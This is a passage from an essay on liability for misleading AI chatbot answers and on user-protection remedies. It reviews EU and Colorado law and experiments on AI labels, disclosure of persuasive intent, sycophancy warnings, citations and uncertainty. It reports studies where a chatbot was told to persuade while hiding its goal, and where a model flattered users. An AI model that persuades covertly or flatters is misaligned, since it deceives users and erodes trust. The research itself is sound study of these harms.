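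Consumer law therefore applies more easily to what a company promises about its chatbot than to what the chatbot writes. Individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute, and the state laws that let consumers sue often require a financial loss. Even a successful case might change little for the worker, because the company could comply by deleting the word "unbiased" from its advertising and leaving the model as it is. Users would then have one less reason to trust the answers too much, but the next worker would get the same reply.

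### Rules that divide liability

Most of the cases above have a single defendant. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for harm that involves several companies, and they have chosen quite different methods.

| Rule | What it covers | How it divides responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, damaged property and lost data from defective products, including software | The victim can claim the full amount from any liable company |
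| EU AI Act | The building and use of AI systems | Providers and deployers have separate duties, which authorities enforce |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Discrimination | Liability follows each party's relative fault |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

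But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or being left with a false belief. Its introductory text also says that information is not a product, so the rules shouldn't apply to the content of media files or e-books.

The EU's top court had made the same distinction under the old directive. In 2021 it ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended treating pain with grated horseradish for "two to five hours" when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the victim could argue that the software was defective because it produced dangerous text, and the company could argue that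 the harm came from information. The new directive doesn't clearly settle who would be right. This makes no difference for the worker, because nobody was injured.

The AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers but does not determine who owes compensation. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its own work. These categories do not always match the usual split between developer and deployer. The technology company is the provider of the model, but the employment office might count as the provider of the chatbot if it had the service built and launched it under the city's name.

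The Act's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026, require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Deployers who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither duty requires an answer to be balanced. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they are purposeful, distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, so the ban wouldn't cover an accidental slant.

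The Act also does not give the worker a claim for compensation. The Munich court noted that the Act adds only a right to complain to the authorities and leaves other legal remedies unchanged. The court still used the Act's definition of a provider to explain why Google was responsible for its AI's statements. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

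Colorado's approach, relative fault, comes closest to dividing blame by what each party did. Suppose an AI hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, one of them loses $100,000, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer that deployed the tool 30%. The developer would normally owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the employer went bankrupt, the applicant would lose the $30,000. Under the European directive's rule for injuries, a victim could collect the whole sum from either company, which would then have to recover the other's share.

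Relative fault seems fairer to the companies, but full liability seems fairer to the victim, who can't know what happened between them. Relative fault also requires exact percentages, which the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment couldn't agree on. But it gives each company a reason to fix what it controls, because neither the developer nor the deployer can escape liability by blaming the other's carelessness.

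A judge could easily apply this method to the minimum-wage reply. The developer's share of the fault would depend on whether it had tested for one-sided answers, and the office's share on whether it had checked the chatbot before launch. But a court divides fault only once somebody has a valid claim. Colorado's rule applies to discrimination, which doesn't include being misled about economics, even if the answer tends to favour employers.

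## What keeps users from being misled, and who can provide it?

Winning a lawsuit might compensate someone misled by an AI answer, but it wouldn't necessarily improve later answers. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to protect users in advance, including warning labels and different kinds of answers. The best test of these remedies is whether people end up with more accurate beliefs. Many experiments measure only what people think of the chatbot, but a worker could trust it less and still believe that the research on the minimum wage is settled.

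### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling people they are talking to an AI, as the EU's AI Act now requires, makes them harder to persuade. In the preregistered experiment, 1,500 UK adults each gave their view on one of 60 policies and then discussed it with GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six turns. The researchers described the chat as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. They told the model to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

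The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups, and only the notices differed. The first group saw no notices. The second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that they were talking to an AI. The third saw the same notices, plus the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
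|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference, although 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. Because a study can be too small to detect an effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and checked whether their data ruled out anything larger. The estimated difference between the first two groups was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. This interval lies within the 3.7-point limits, so the label may have had a very small effect but almost certainly not a large one.

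The label probably failed because it told people something they already knew. At least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions halved its influence. People who saw the disclosure also argued against the chatbot more in their heads and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered, and learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal might make anyone suspicious. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices.

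This remedy suits campaigns better than it suits the employment office. The office had no persuasive goal to disclose, so an honest notice about its intentions would have reassured the shop worker without removing the slant.

### Warning people about flattery

Some bills, including ones in California and New York, involve warning users about harmful chatbot behaviour. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified.

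A quarter of the participants saw no banner above the chat, and the others saw one of three. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI. The next added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also said that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Participants then rated how objective the chatbot had seemed, from 1 to 7. The two stronger warnings each lowered this rating by 0.11 standard deviations, while the mildest had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings also reduced trust and made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. But none of the warnings significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

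Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. That conclusion seems a little too strong. The two stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 for objectivity. The researchers had planned to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more, but the confidence intervals for the stronger warnings' effect on belief in being right included benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly, though even a benefit of 0.20 would be small.

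Disclosing intent may have worked so much better than warning about flattery because the intent notice stated exactly which view the chatbot would push, whereas the flattery warning said only that it "may" agree too much. DiGiuseppe and Robison similarly found that naming a political side made ChatGPT less persuasive but a general warning about bias didn't. People may also find it easier to resist a stranger's view of a policy than praise for their own conduct.

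### Naming sources

Links let careful readers check an answer, but they can also reassure people who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers on public issues to a representative sample of American adults. References increased trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), another live experiment, found that even random citations increased trust, although people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

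Many people don't check the answers AI gives them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but didn't make participants feel they needed to check them. When participants did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more relied less on the underlying evidence, so the people who most need links to sources may benefit least from them.

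Checking an answer doesn't guarantee an independent view either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but even distrustful participants tended to look for agreement with what the chatbot had told them. Participants also treated one supporting source as enough.

Citations can work better when they show the reader the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window showing the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. They tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. That is better than raising trust in every claim, but these citations wouldn't reveal a study that the answer had left out.

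### Stating uncertainty

An answer can also indicate how confident the model is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that advised watering a snake plant every day. The researchers added signs of high or low confidence to some answers, regardless of whether those answers were correct.

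On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. A confidence label therefore influenced people about as much as whether the answer was correct, which is helpful only if the label is reliable. The labels stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was correct, but the shop worker would never find out.

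Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to.

Highlighting uncertain passages has had mixed results. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped people notice errors in AI search answers and make more accurate decisions. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting reduced trust even when it marked some passages as high-confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking the AI's confidence in the relationships it described made people click fewer links and run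 fewer searches, perhaps because the markings seemed like a substitute for checking.

These experiments mostly concern whether the model's statements are correct. The worker needs to know how divided the research is, which a confidence score for each sentence doesn't measure.

### Showing rival views

Including the other side addresses the worker's problem most directly. The best evidence that this affects beliefs comes from the smaller test in the eight-week study of hidden persuasion, where a chatbot's favourable account of social media moved opinions more than a balanced account did. The test doesn't show whether the people who got the balanced account understood the evidence better.

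Other studies have found modest benefits. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had people reflect on a policy before discussing it in a group. Those guided by an AI reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than those who reflected without one (by 0.17 standard deviations). After the group discussion, these two groups and a control group scored similarly on most measures.

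*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with AI models to deliberative polls, in which ordinary people study an issue and discuss it together. About 44% of participants said the AI had changed their views on American political issues. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI conversations did the same.

Sending people to a search engine instead of a chatbot may not be much better. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people who researched a debated topic with a chatbot gained an average of 2.77 new arguments, compared with 2.58 for those who used a search engine. Similar proportions of both groups changed their attitudes.

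Presenting rival views can still create false balance, and users who want approval may read an even-handed reply as agreement. An answer on the minimum wage should therefore explain each side's evidence, not just report that opinions differ.

### Saying whose judgement it is

A smaller change would be to name whoever has a stake in the claim, replacing "Studies show" with "Retailers' groups argue, citing some studies". No user experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only this wording and measured what people believed afterwards. The intent experiment suggests that naming the interested party could help, but its notice revealed a deliberate attempt to persuade, which is more alarming than the name of a trade association.

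Developers could make their models give fewer verdicts. Cheng, Lam and colleagues, who studied people's use of chatbots as oracles, tested two ways of doing this for personal questions. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", an oracular reply recommends a choice, while a less oracular one might describe what PhD programmes involve or ask what the person hopes to gain.

One method was to state the user's goal in the prompt. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that users wanted to work the matter out for themselves. When the models had to guess the goal, the three commercial ones guessed about half the time (47 to 58%) that the user wanted a fast answer. The other method was to train four openly available models on pairs of replies, rewarding the less oracular reply in each pair. Both methods reduced verdicts by similar amounts, but the models that gave the fewest verdicts also got the lowest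 quality scores from an automated judge.

The researchers then asked 198 people to compare original replies with less oracular ones. Participants preferred the less oracular reply 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the less oracular one 53.1% of the time, but this was not significantly different from chance. The researchers did not measure whether the less oracular replies changed people's decisions or made them less dependent on the model.

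A reply that gives fewer verdicts can still be slanted. The minimum-wage reply left out research without ever telling the worker what to think about the increase, so removing verdicts wouldn't have fixed the omission.

### The cost of distrust

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 accurate and 20 misleading, and users believe them all. If a warning makes users reject a quarter of the answers at random, they will reject 5 misleading answers but also 20 accurate ones. The warning might still be worthwhile if misleading answers did much more harm than accurate ones did good, but a remedy that helped users tell misleading answers from accurate ones would be far better.

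DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings made a chatbot less effective at correcting people's mistakes. Disclosing persuasive intent may have the same drawback. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment argued from facts and evidence, so the notice may have kept some people from learning something true. A health department that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination could lose influence in the same way.

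Safeguards that make people rely less on AI advice can do harm, because the advice is often good. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an AI made people more accurate on average when a question had a correct answer, even though the model measurably flattered them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people got AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. The remedies included a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and advice that only implied the answer. The paper concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on it without helping people tell good advice from bad.

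Changing the model avoids some of these drawbacks but has others. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model made to give less weight to users' opinions may also give less weight to their evidence. If a worker mentions the payroll study that the reply left out, a good model should revise its answer.

Users may also dislike changes that make a model less misleading. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. The AI made writers seem more opinionated and more competent, among other changes. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. Training the AI to reduce the distortions worked, but it also made writers less willing to accept the text. A developer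 that judges its model by users' immediate approval therefore has a reason not to reduce the distortions.

### Who can apply each remedy

Most of these remedies are out of the user's hands.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Developer or deployer; regulator can require it | Good evidence that it does little to reduce persuasion in chats |
| Disclosure of persuasive intent | Deployer; regulator can require and audit it | Halved persuasion in one large experiment |
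| Warning about flattery | Developer or deployer; regulator can require it | Slightly lowered trust and perceived objectivity, with no reliable effect on beliefs about the conflict |
| Links to sources | Developer or deployer | Often raise trust even when invalid; better results when the evidence is easy to see |
| Stated uncertainty | Developer or deployer | Mixed; helped people notice errors in one study |
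| Rival views | Developer or deployer; user can ask for them | A balanced account moved opinions less than a favourable one |
| Saying whose judgement it is | Source, in its own text; developer or deployer, in the answer | No direct user test |
| Fewer verdicts | Developer by retraining; deployer or user by instruction | Changes replies; no test of effects on decisions |
| Consistency training | Developer | Makes answers more even; no test of effects on users' beliefs |
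| Checking elsewhere | User | Common, but often starts from the chatbot's answer |

It is unfair to blame people for failing to do what they couldn't do, so responsibility for a harm partly depends on the power to prevent it. This excuses the shop worker, but not an office that could have added the missing research in an afternoon.

The developer and the office have a duty to use their power to keep users from being misled because they chose to offer the public a chatbot. Power alone doesn't make someone responsible. An economist who happened to see the worker's screen could have corrected the reply in a minute, but had no part in offering the chatbot.

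That power includes the ability to test which remedies work. Cheng, Lam and colleagues could retrain only openly available models because they had no access to the commercial ones. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can test new designs on people making real searches, and that they are unlikely to publish the results. A company that rejects a remedy as unproven may therefore be the only one able to test it properly.

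Regulators can make companies disclose what users have no way to discover, though they can't write better answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on the honesty of the deployer that writes it, and argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the system prompt, which users never see.
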